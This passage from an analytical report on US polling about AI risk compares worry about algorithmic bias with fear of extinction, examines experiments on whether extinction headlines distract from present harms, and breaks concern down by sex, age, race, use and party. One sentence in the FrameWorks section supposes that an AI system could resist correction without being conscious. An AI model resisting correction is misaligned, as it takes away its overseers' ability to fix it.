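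Pew's list had no question about extinction or loss of control. The groups therefore show that people who worry about bias also tend to worry about other near-term harms, but not whether the most alarmed group is also the most afraid of catastrophe. Given the Pulse correlation, it probably is.

The road safety results suggest why such different worries go together. Groups more concerned about AI also saw bigger problems on their local roads, including speeding, drunk driving and drivers distracted by phones. Few people would worry about speeding because they worry about biased algorithms. Rafe and colleagues interpret the pattern through the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people judge all sorts of dangers according to their broader worldview. The pattern could also come from a more anxious temperament or a habit of choosing strong answers.

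Whichever of these is right, part of the link between fear of bias and fear of extinction may have little to do with AI. The number of people who hold both worries is the same either way, but the reason for the link matters to a campaigner who hopes to turn one worry into the other, because two worries that both come from someone's temperament need not influence each other.

### Fears in people's own words

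All of these surveys told respondents which dangers to consider. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) instead asked 330 participants, who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views, to describe their fears in their own words, and then sorted the answers into themes. This avoided people's tendencies to agree with survey statements and to choose high ratings.

Fewer job opportunities came up most often, with 144 mentions, followed by irresponsible use of AI by countries or businesses with 66 and misinformation with 55. AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth with 49, and bias in AI, such as ethnic or gender bias, came seventh with 26. AI gaining consciousness, which some people may have associated with losing control of it, had 19 mentions.

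Participants mentioned bias or uncontrollable AI 75 times in total, so at least 255 of the 330, or 77%, mentioned neither. At most 26 could have mentioned both, and the true number was probably much lower. If the two fears were unrelated and nobody mentioned either one twice, about four people would have mentioned both by chance, which is too few to support any conclusion about whether people with one fear tend to have the other.

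When a pollster describes bias and danger to humanity, the same people tend to agree that both are serious. When people answer in their own words, they write most often about jobs. The overlap between the two worries, including the 0.49 from Pulse, therefore lies largely in how people react to a question, and only a small minority seem to have both in mind before anyone asks.

### Do the two worries rise and fall together?

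A correlation within one survey can't show whether the two worries change together over time, and Pulse is the only known survey to have repeated questions about both in the same form. Rethink Priorities found essentially no change between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025 in agreement with either the danger statement or the original ethics statement. Support for faster development rose very slightly. Because agreement with both statements stayed nearly constant, these results can't show whether the worries move together or whether an event could have changed one without the other.

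Answers to YouGov's question about extinction barely changed over much of the same period. Concern rose only in June 2025, after Rethink Priorities had finished its second wave, so no one was asking a matching question about bias when fear of extinction began to rise.

Apart from Pulse, few polls have repeated a question on bias. Pew's 55% comes from a single poll in August 2024, and Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey described the problem at such length that its results can't serve as an earlier data point. Pew asked in both 2021 and 2024 whose views AI's designers take into account. This is the closest thing to a trend, but it measures opinion of the people who build AI more than worry about what AI does. YouGov's series on extinction began only in April 2023, so it barely overlaps in time with the questions on bias.

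A monthly survey with both statements could have shown whether the alarm of September 2026 raised worry about bias along with fear of extinction. In a comment under Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), *Pulse 2024*, Moss wrote that the team had first wanted to run Pulse every month to follow reactions to particular events, but had moved to a quarterly plan after its funding changed.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better still, because it could show whether those who became more afraid of extinction also became more worried about bias. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had a suitable panel in 2026, but it didn't ask about bias or extinction, and it asked each of its questions about particular effects of AI, such as effects on jobs and privacy, in only one wave.

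## Does hearing about extinction make people care less about bias?

Hearing about extinction probably doesn't make people care much less about bias, at least in the minutes afterward. The best evidence comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran at the University of Zurich between February and June 2024. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make its present harms seem less serious. The experiments do not rule out a small effect, and they did not test how years of such headlines affect the public or governments.

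### Four groups and five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys. They balanced each sample by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with a few lines of opening text. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. People did not choose their group, so a difference between groups that is larger than sampling error can be attributed to the headlines.

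ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. This makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, since most people also come across AI in tabloids, films and posts from friends.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
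- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third. Participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in the first two experiments and all of the statements in the third.

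### What the headlines changed

The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the adjusted p-values set a stricter standard. An adjusted value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

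| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability for existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability for existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability for immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
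| Capability for immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In two experiments, the headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This shows that participants took in the headlines, so the lack of a consistent effect on their views of immediate harms can't be explained by people skipping the text.

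Six of the seven changes for immediate harms are increases, including the only one that remained significant after adjustment, a rise of 0.18 points in the first experiment. If anything, reading that AI might end humanity seems to have made people slightly more willing to believe that it could do other damage too. That fits the survey evidence that most people have a general tendency to worry about AI. However, when Hoes and Gilardi looked for the increase again, it was smaller and no longer significant.

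The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of bias in the second experiment. The contrast effect proposed in the BMJ, in which bias seems trivial beside annihilation, would produce this result. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may consider a biased hiring program less significant than before, but no less likely. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

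### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that an effect is absent, or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. A confidence interval helps to tell these apart. Hoes and Gilardi state the effects with p-values, from which the intervals can be worked out approximately:

standard error = size of effect / z

Here z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the unadjusted p-value, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the effect. In the third experiment, the effect on perceived impact was 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. That gives a z of about 0.76, a standard error of about 0.15 and an interval from −0.2 to 0.4. The same calculation gives intervals of −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to 0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale.

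The third experiment therefore makes it unlikely that any of the three measures fell by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The average would fall by 0.2 if one person in ten lowered their rating by two points and everyone else's stayed the same. Whether a fall that small matters is a judgement, but it would not mean that the public had forgotten about bias.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss. Its drop in perceived impact has an unadjusted p-value below 0.005, and even the widest interval consistent with that runs from about −0.7 to −0.1. Adjusting for multiple tests raised the p-value to 0.051, just above the threshold. This kind of adjustment makes researchers less likely to report effects that don't exist but more likely to miss real ones, which is a drawback when the conclusion is that there is no effect.

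If the true effect was the same in both experiments, results as different as −0.42 and 0.11 would arise only about once in a hundred times, so some difference between the experiments may have affected the results. Half of the second sample was British. Participants in the third experiment also rated every statement, so even the control group had to think about several catastrophes while judging present harms. If thinking about extinction makes bias look smaller, that could have happened in all four groups, and comparing them would not show it. A rough average of the two results is −0.15 points, with an interval from about −0.35 to 0.05.

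The article's title, which states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", is therefore somewhat too strong. In their results, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. No replication by other researchers is known as of early December 2026.

### Were people more worried about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about its existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described respondents as "much more worried about present risks".

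None of the three measures covered how worried people were. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and that those harms were more likely within ten years, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. The results therefore don't show which danger worries people more, only that people consider present harms more likely, which hardly anyone disputes because some have already happened.

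The equal impact ratings are odd, because a catastrophe for all of humanity would be far larger than an unfair loan decision. Perhaps, as Zhang and Dafoe suspected of their 2018 respondents, people give lower ratings to outcomes they don't expect, even when told to assume the outcome occurs. Or the scale may be too short, since someone who rates job losses eight out of ten can rate human extinction only two points higher.

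Clearer Thinking's survey did measure concern, and its results were less lopsided. Misinformation and scams worried its participants more than superintelligence did, but discrimination did not clearly worry them more. Gilardi's claim may therefore be right for some immediate harms, but it is doubtful for bias.

### Five headlines and three years of news

By February 2024, extinction had been in the news for most of a year, so the control group had already heard the warning even though it read no headlines in the experiment. The experiments therefore measured the effect of repeating the warning to people who had already heard it. If the coverage in 2023 had made Americans less attentive to bias, it would have affected all four groups alike, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

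Hearing many warnings about extinction could affect people differently from hearing one. People may get used to the warnings, so that each new one affects them less. They may also come to equate AI danger with robots and superintelligence, and stop seeing a biased risk score as an example of it. To find out, researchers would have to send people different news for months and survey them at intervals, or follow a panel through a period of heavy coverage.

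The ratings also don't measure salience, or how much people think about bias when nobody asks. A better test would have people read about extinction and then describe in their own words what worries them about AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings, although they also asked some participants to rank outcomes and gave some the chance to sign a petition, which come closer to measuring priorities and behaviour.

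A news story about extinction may also displace one about wrongful arrests, so that some readers do not learn about the arrests. Comparing people who read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks would come closer to measuring this effect than comparing them with people who read nothing, which leaves it out.

That group's ratings could also have shown whether hearing about bias makes people care less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi plotted the ratings of all four groups in the third experiment, but their article concentrates on extinction headlines and doesn't estimate this reverse effect. The two effects could differ. A story about a present harm might make a later catastrophe more believable by showing that AI systems already go wrong, or it might make the catastrophe seem far-fetched compared with harm to a real victim.

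### How easily does information change worry about AI?

The lack of distraction in the Zurich results would be unsurprising if information of any kind hardly changed people's worries about AI. The evidence on how much information changes these worries is mixed, and its amount and slant seem to matter.

In Clearer Thinking's survey, people who read longer descriptions of AI's dangers were only 0.14 points more concerned, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who read one-sentence definitions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had settled views, been too worried for more detail to add much, or based their concern on values as much as facts. He concludes that the extra information made no difference, but a confidence interval centred on 0.14 that includes zero must also extend to at least 0.28, so the true effect could have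 been twice as large as the one he found. Both groups had also just read about AI's dangers, and one sentence may be enough to bring them to mind.

The predicted date made little difference either. In a March 2024 experiment described by UC Merced, the university's Anil Menon and a colleague told three randomly assigned groups that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read that the breakthrough was two years away were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was 36 years away. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". For jobs, at least, the result goes against an assumption critics of extinction warnings often make, that the public sees a distant danger and a present one quite differently.

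One-sided texts have moved opinion further. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment that predates ChatGPT, participants read either a hopeful sentence saying AI could solve many of the world's problems or a gloomy one saying it might open a "Pandora's box" and mentioning the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the gloomy one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Full articles can have a larger effect than single sentences. In May 2024, Americans read either about 400 words on AI's dangers, laid out like a news story, or only a definition of AI. Those who read the article rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The article listed several dangers together, so the result doesn't show how a warning about one danger affects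 worry about another.

An hour-long event about AI extinction had a moderate effect on the views of people who had chosen to attend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 attendees' answers before and after the event. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

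Most of the audience, 61%, gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points, compared with three points among those who had heard a great deal. This is a reason to be careful in applying the Zurich results to the autumn of 2026, when news of extinction warnings probably reached many people who had paid little attention before. But the Harvard survey is weak evidence. It had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. It also had no question about bias, so it can't show whether newcomers who became more afraid of extinction became less concerned about bias.

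### Calming one fear to make room for the other

The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that studies how to explain social problems to the public. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common way of thinking in which AI and humans are opponents. The institute argues that this can "crowd out" people's understanding of how AI amplifies human prejudice, because they see a machine acting on its own and forget the people who chose its data. This resembles the distraction hypothesis, except that the supposed distraction is a habit of thought that headlines might encourage, and it includes fears about jobs and laziness as well as takeover.

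The institute therefore tried explaining that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and has no awareness or consciousness. Some participants in its interviews and focus groups had first argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured by the explanation and began to talk about AI as something people could control.

That shift appeared in conversations with small numbers of people. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists 36 participants in the focus groups and 50 in each of two rounds of interviews. The interviews compared people's answers before and after a message but had no control group, and participants may have guessed what the interviewer hoped to hear.

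For its larger tests, the institute surveyed 7,867 adults from opt-in panels in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. It gave random groups a short message to read for at least 30 seconds and compared them with people who read nothing. Explaining how society produces the data that AI learns from made people more likely to understand that biased results can harm poorer people and communities of color. The experiments show that people can learn about bias, but because the messages covered only how AI works and its biases, they don't show whether fear of extinction makes that learning harder.

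The institute also noticed that telling people AI isn't conscious may reinforce their belief that it is objective, since a machine without feelings might seem to have no prejudices. Calming the fear of a takeover could then make people less alert to bias, which counts against a simple trade-off between the two worries. The institute therefore recommends combining the message with an explanation of biased data.

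The reassurance is also incomplete, because an AI system could pursue badly specified goals and resist correction without being conscious. The institute removed a popular reason for fearing AI, but people who fear it for other reasons might react differently.

### Distraction in politics

After the Zurich results appeared in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had abandoned the argument more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not what changed his mind. He distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened.

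Narayanan's example for policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. Narayanan thought the safety and ethics camps had helped each other from that point on, despite being generally unwilling to work together. The order is a good counterexample to the idea that attention to one danger always reduces attention to the other, but it can't show what the administration would have done about discrimination if it had heard less about extinction.

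Some still argue that talk of extinction distracts public debate and policy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debate about whether a future system might escape human control pushes aside questions about who owns data, who uses up water and power, and who profits. It adds that fear of catastrophe can lead to licensing rules that large laboratories can afford but smaller competitors can't. Survey experiments on individuals can't refute this argument, because a government might neglect a problem that the public still cares about.

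Opposition to nearby AI data centers fits the argument less well. It grew between Quinnipiac's March and September 2026 polls, even though the second poll came just after the year's loudest warnings about extinction. Opposition might have grown more without those warnings, but they plainly didn't make people forget about the data centers.

Some of those who fear extinction have the opposite complaint, that concern about bias has damaged their cause. They say that officials in the Trump administration and many members of Congress came to associate "safety" with attempts to police what chatbots say about race and politics, and stopped listening before anyone could explain the danger of losing control of AI. The evidence is mostly advocates' own experience in Washington. In this account, officials dismissed the risk of extinction because they linked it to a cause they disliked, rather than because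 bias distracted them from it.

The two camps' policies can also conflict or overlap, whatever the public thinks. Money spent on auditing courtroom software can't go to research on controlling advanced AI. Requiring outside testing before a system's release could serve both aims. Some campaigners for a halt to AI development argue that a halt would also limit present harms, whereas fixing those harms one at a time might make it easier for companies to keep building more powerful systems. People who doubt that such systems are coming soon have no reason to give up those fixes in favor of a halt.

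Warnings of catastrophe may not be necessary to win support for regulation. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from a firm that tests political messages, respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from future AI. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. The firm told respondents the policies were necessary because the leading companies were not taking safety seriously, which invited agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues had likewise found that messages about existential risk were the least likely to seem compelling to Americans. None of the six policies dealt with discrimination, so Engagious' results don't show whether people who fear catastrophe would support rules against biased algorithms just as readily.

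## Which groups worry more, and about which danger?

Women worry more about AI than men in nearly every survey, but no other group is the most worried about every danger. For years older Americans were the most uneasy about AI in general, but in 2023 younger ones were far more afraid of extinction. White adults are more concerned about AI in general than Black adults, who are more doubtful that it will reduce racial bias. Frequent AI users are more hopeful about its effect on the country than people who never use it, but in 2023 they were also more afraid that it would end humanity.

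The last column of this table covers questions about extinction, superintelligence and danger to humanity, which don't always give the same result.

| Trait | General worry | Worry about bias | Fear of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | Women worry more | Women slightly ahead at most | Women agree more that AI is a danger |
| Age | Older adults well ahead until 2024, much less so now | Older adults agree more that bias and privacy need attention | Under-30s fear extinction more, but older adults agree more that AI is a danger |
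| Race | White adults more concerned in Pew's survey | About equal for bias and privacy together, but Black adults are more doubtful about AI in hiring | Only white adults clearly put danger to humanity above bias |
| Income and education | Surveys disagree | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Religion and spirituality | Religious or spiritual people worry a little more | No clear gap | Spiritual people worry more about superintelligence |
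| Use and knowledge of AI | Non-users expect worse effects | No clear gap by knowledge | Frequent users feared extinction more in 2023 |

### Women and men

Pew Research Center (2025) found that in August 2024, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, while 7% of women and 15% of men were more excited than concerned. The sample had more than 2,600 people of each sex, so a gap of more than about three points is unlikely to be due to chance.

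In Rethink Priorities' early 2025 survey, women also worried more than men about AI in daily life, and agreed more that AI endangers humanity and that bias and privacy need attention. They were less supportive of faster AI development.

Men and women probably differ little in how much they worry about AI bias. They gave similar answers about most of the seven worries on Pew's 2024 list, which included bias. McClain and colleagues single out the loss of human connection, which greatly worried 63% of women and 52% of men. Women's greater unease about AI therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from a greater fear of biased decisions.

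McClain and colleagues found that among AI experts, women were far more worried than men about bias. 64% of the women thought AI's designers did a poor job of taking women's views into account, compared with 31% of the men. The gap was smaller among the public, at 38% of women and 30% of men. Women who work on AI may have seen the problem for themselves or read more of the research on it. However, only about a fifth of the experts were women.

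Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a similar pattern from the Clearer Thinking survey of 403 people. Women's average concern across the 16 worries was slightly higher than men's after allowing for age, income, politics and other traits. For individual worries, being a woman had a correlation above 0.15 only with concern about autonomous weapons and inequality (0.17 each). The correlations for discrimination and superintelligence were 0.15 or lower.

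Women may worry more about AI in general partly because they expect to gain less from it. In Pew's survey, 18% of women and 31% of men thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Differences in experience with AI don't seem to fully explain the gap. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, based on a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults, still shows a gap after allowing for use of tools such as ChatGPT, with women scoring 0.27 points higher on a seven-point scale of concern. The scale combined worries as different as over-policing and conscious robots, so it can't show which danger accounts for the gap.

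### Young and old

The age gap in general concern about AI has changed more than any other gap. These are the shares of each age group who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
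| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group in 2023. Since then it has risen another 13 points among under-30s, fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, and hardly changed in the other two groups. The two large shifts roughly cancel out, so the national figure has stayed flat. Excitement among under-30s fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

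In Rethink Priorities' early 2025 survey, older adults, especially those 65 or over, agreed more than younger adults with the statements about danger and about ethics, and were more opposed to faster development. This is compatible with Pew's results because Pew's series shows how fast each group's concern changed, while Rethink Priorities compared the groups at one moment. Pew also found more concern among older people in June 2025, when 56% of the oldest group and 47% of the youngest were more concerned than excited. By 2026 the difference was four points, small enough to be chance, so a new survey with the same statements might find a smaller age gap.

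Fear of extinction, by contrast, was more common among younger adults. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. A few months later, Pew found that older people were more concerned than younger people about AI in daily life, by 61% to 42%. Older people may dislike chatbots and automated phone lines without believing that AI threatens human survival.

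Much of the age gap in worry about extinction has little to do with AI. YouGov found that 62% of under-30s and 29% of the oldest group were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, and that 30% and 13%, respectively, thought this at least somewhat likely within ten years. The age gap was about as large for asteroids, climate change and alien invasion as for AI. There was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war, perhaps because older people remember the Cold War and find those threats easier to take seriously. The gap over aliens suggests that some young respondents were more willing to say they were concerned about an unusual threat.

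The contrast between YouGov and Rethink Priorities also affects how to read the 2024 correlation of 0.49 between worry about danger to humanity and worry about ethical risks. If older people agree more than younger people that AI is a danger but worry less about extinction, the danger statement is a poor substitute for a question about extinction. However, the surveys were nearly two years apart, and the age pattern could have reversed in between.

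By 2026, young adults were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 or over. The gap was much larger for harm to the environment (67% and 35%) and smaller for harm to privacy (72% and 64%).

Polls differ on whether young people are also the most worried about jobs. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll described Generation Z, the youngest adults, as the most pessimistic. Pew found in June that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same share as among people aged 30 to 64. But in a May survey by CBS News (2026), younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. CBS suggested this might be because younger people were more familiar with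 AI.

Familiarity can't fully explain who worries about AI, since the same young people can like the technology and fear its consequences. YouGov (2026) found in February that younger adults were more likely to have used AI and to trust it. In *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, a polling firm describes younger voters as both the heaviest users and the most worried about the long-term economic effects. Another YouGov (2026) poll, in May, found that most under-30s thought AI was unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone, but 45% thought it was likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 or over.

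### Race and exposure to bias

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 Pulse survey, agreement that ethical risks should get more attention than speculative harms was about the same in every racial group. Rethink Priorities had looked for greater worry among racial minorities, whom biased algorithms can harm in particular.

White adults were the only racial or ethnic group who clearly agreed more that AI endangers humanity than that ethical risks should come first. This was partly because they were the largest group, so the survey could detect a smaller difference among them than among Black, Hispanic or Asian adults.

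The statement was also a weak test of the expectation because it covered privacy as well as bias, and privacy matters to people of every race.

Pew's questions about race are more relevant and show a gap between Black and white adults. In 2024, 46% of Black adults thought that AI's designers did a poor job of taking Black people's experiences and views into account, compared with 37% of white adults. But Hispanic adults were no more critical than white adults of how designers treated Hispanic people's views (37% and 38%). McClain and colleagues call the racial differences on these questions mostly modest.

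The gap also appears in the December 2022 survey about hiring, according to results by race reported by Capital B, a news organisation for Black communities. Among people who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 47% of Black adults expected more use of AI to improve matters, compared with 54% of white and Hispanic adults and 64% of Asian adults. A fifth of the Black adults thought AI would make the bias worse, compared with 13% of everyone who saw a problem. Even so, more than twice as many Black adults in this group expected AI to help as to do harm.

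Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites earlier research in which Black respondents were more concerned than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. It also cites a 2023 experiment on crime-prediction software in which Black and white respondents did not differ in their trust or willingness to share data. People's answers may depend on whether they have encountered that kind of system, and few can tell when software has judged them unfairly.

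In Pew's 2024 survey, 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of Black adults, 47% of Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults. The Asian figure represents only English speakers. White Americans are older on average, and older people were much more concerned in 2024, so age may account for some of the difference. Black adults are still more suspicious of AI's designers than white adults are, which a question about general concern alone would not show.

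None of these questions measures how worried each racial group is about bias. Pew's report gives the share of people highly concerned about bias only for the public as a whole, but researchers could calculate this share by race from the survey data that Rafe and colleagues used.

In its account of the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities lists white adults among the groups with more daily worry in the summary, but non-white adults in the main text. The main text is probably right, because Rethink Priorities adds there that Asian Americans worried more than white Americans, and calls this surprising because Asian Americans slightly favored faster development. But Pew had found much less concern among Asian adults six months earlier. The 2025 result is too doubtful to support a claim about either group.

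### Income, education and religion

Income is a poor guide to who worries about AI, because the survey results are small and contradictory. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, poorer Americans worried more about AI in their daily lives. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found that richer people were more concerned, but only by 0.04 points on the seven-point scale for each step up in income. Travis M. found no relationship with income. These surveys asked about different things, and poorer people could easily think about AI more often than richer people without being more troubled by election deepfakes or robot carers.

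Education predicts support for AI more reliably than it predicts lower worry. In the May 2024 survey, better-educated people were more in favor of developing AI and more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, but they were about as concerned as everyone else about the eight listed outcomes. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that college graduates were already more supportive of developing AI in 2018, after controlling for age, sex, race, income and party.

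Religious people were more concerned in the May 2024 survey. Each step up a seven-point religiosity scale was associated with 0.08 points more concern, or about half a point between people who were not at all religious and those who were very religious. That difference is larger than the gap between women and men.

Travis M. asked separately about being religious and being spiritual, and only spirituality predicted overall concern. Spirituality is also one of the few traits that correlated differently with concern about the two dangers. It correlated at 0.20 with concern about superintelligence, but its correlation with concern about discrimination did not pass the 0.15 cut-off. Political leaning was the only trait that passed the cut-off for discrimination, with conservatives slightly less concerned.

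A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in answers. Travis M. also tested 12 traits against 16 worries, which gave 192 chances to find a correlation by luck, but the result for superintelligence is strong enough to survive a strict correction for that many tests. It is unclear why spiritual people worry more. Travis M. suggests an interest in moral or existential questions, which would fit the subject.

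### People who use AI and people who don't

Annenberg divided its June–July 2026 sample by AI use in the past month: non-users, light users (up to "a few times") and heavy users (many times or almost every day). The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
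| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about the country and education, but roughly as worried about privacy and jobs. They seem to see more benefits from AI, but not fewer harms. This would explain why someone who relies on a chatbot every day can still tell a pollster that AI threatens jobs.

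Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, or hopeful people may be more willing to use it. Annenberg interviewed most of its panel twice, so it could check whether people who started using AI between the two waves became more optimistic. However, its published results only compare the groups within each wave.

In the same survey, 34% of people aged 65 or over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of under-30s. Users in general were less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but young adults were more pessimistic than the oldest group even though more of them used AI. Comparing young and old people with similar AI use would probably show a wider gap in pessimism.

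Worry about extinction showed the opposite pattern in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so the frequent users weren't just more anxious in general.

Age probably explains some of that gap, since young people were more concerned about extinction and tend to use AI more, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, one would expect about 60% of them to be concerned, and some were certainly older.

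YouGov's and Annenberg's results are compatible because they concern different fears. Someone who has watched an AI system do difficult work may find it easier to believe both that AI will help the country and that a later version could be dangerous. Someone who has never used AI may expect it to make schools and news worse but regard extinction as science fiction. AI users also changed between early 2023, when they were a minority of early adopters, and the summer of 2026, when about four in five adults had used AI in the past month. Today's frequent users may therefore no longer fear extinction more than other people do.

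In the Clearer Thinking survey, people's self-rated knowledge of AI had no detectable relationship with how much they worried about it. The correlation with average concern was −0.06, and self-rated knowledge didn't predict concern about any particular danger either. But only one participant claimed to have no knowledge and only ten called themselves experts, so the survey is weak evidence about people at either extreme. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of what people actually know.

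### How little these traits explain

Travis M. put all 12 traits, including age, sex, education, income, religion, politics and knowledge of AI, into one statistical model. Together they accounted for 8% of the variation in people's average concern. That figure is slightly too high, because a model with 12 traits and at most 374 complete sets of answers would account for about 3% by chance even if none of the traits mattered. The usual correction lowers the 8% to about 5%.

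The model may miss some real differences. Income, education and social class overlap, so including all three can make each look unimportant. The model also averaged 16 worries, which would hide a group that was more afraid of extinction but less afraid of something else. Young people's worries about AI were mixed in this way in 2023.

Still, even when two groups' averages differ, most of their members usually have similar levels of worry. On Pew's question in 2024, for example, a randomly chosen woman had only about a 56% chance of being more concerned than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half.

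Small subgroups are a further problem because they have large margins of error. Pew's 763 respondents under 30 in 2024 had a margin of 4.1 points, more than double that of the whole sample. Annenberg had only 213 under-30s in its summer survey, and weighting reduced the effective sample to about 128, which gives a margin of almost nine points. The share of them expecting AI to harm the country fell from 53% to 47% between the two waves, a change that could easily be chance. The 17-point gap between them and people aged 65 or over is too large to be easily explained by chance.

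## Do Democrats and Republicans worry about the same dangers?

Democrats and Republicans mostly worry about the same dangers, but Democrats now worry more about nearly all of them. Republicans were more concerned when Pew Research Center first asked about AI in daily life in 2021, and the two parties became equally concerned only in 2025. Democrats tend to worry more about bias in the surveys that compare the parties. Fear of extinction was about equally common on the left and the right in 2023, but by September 2026 it was much more common among liberals.

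### How the parties drew level

The table shows the share of each party who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| July–August 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% |

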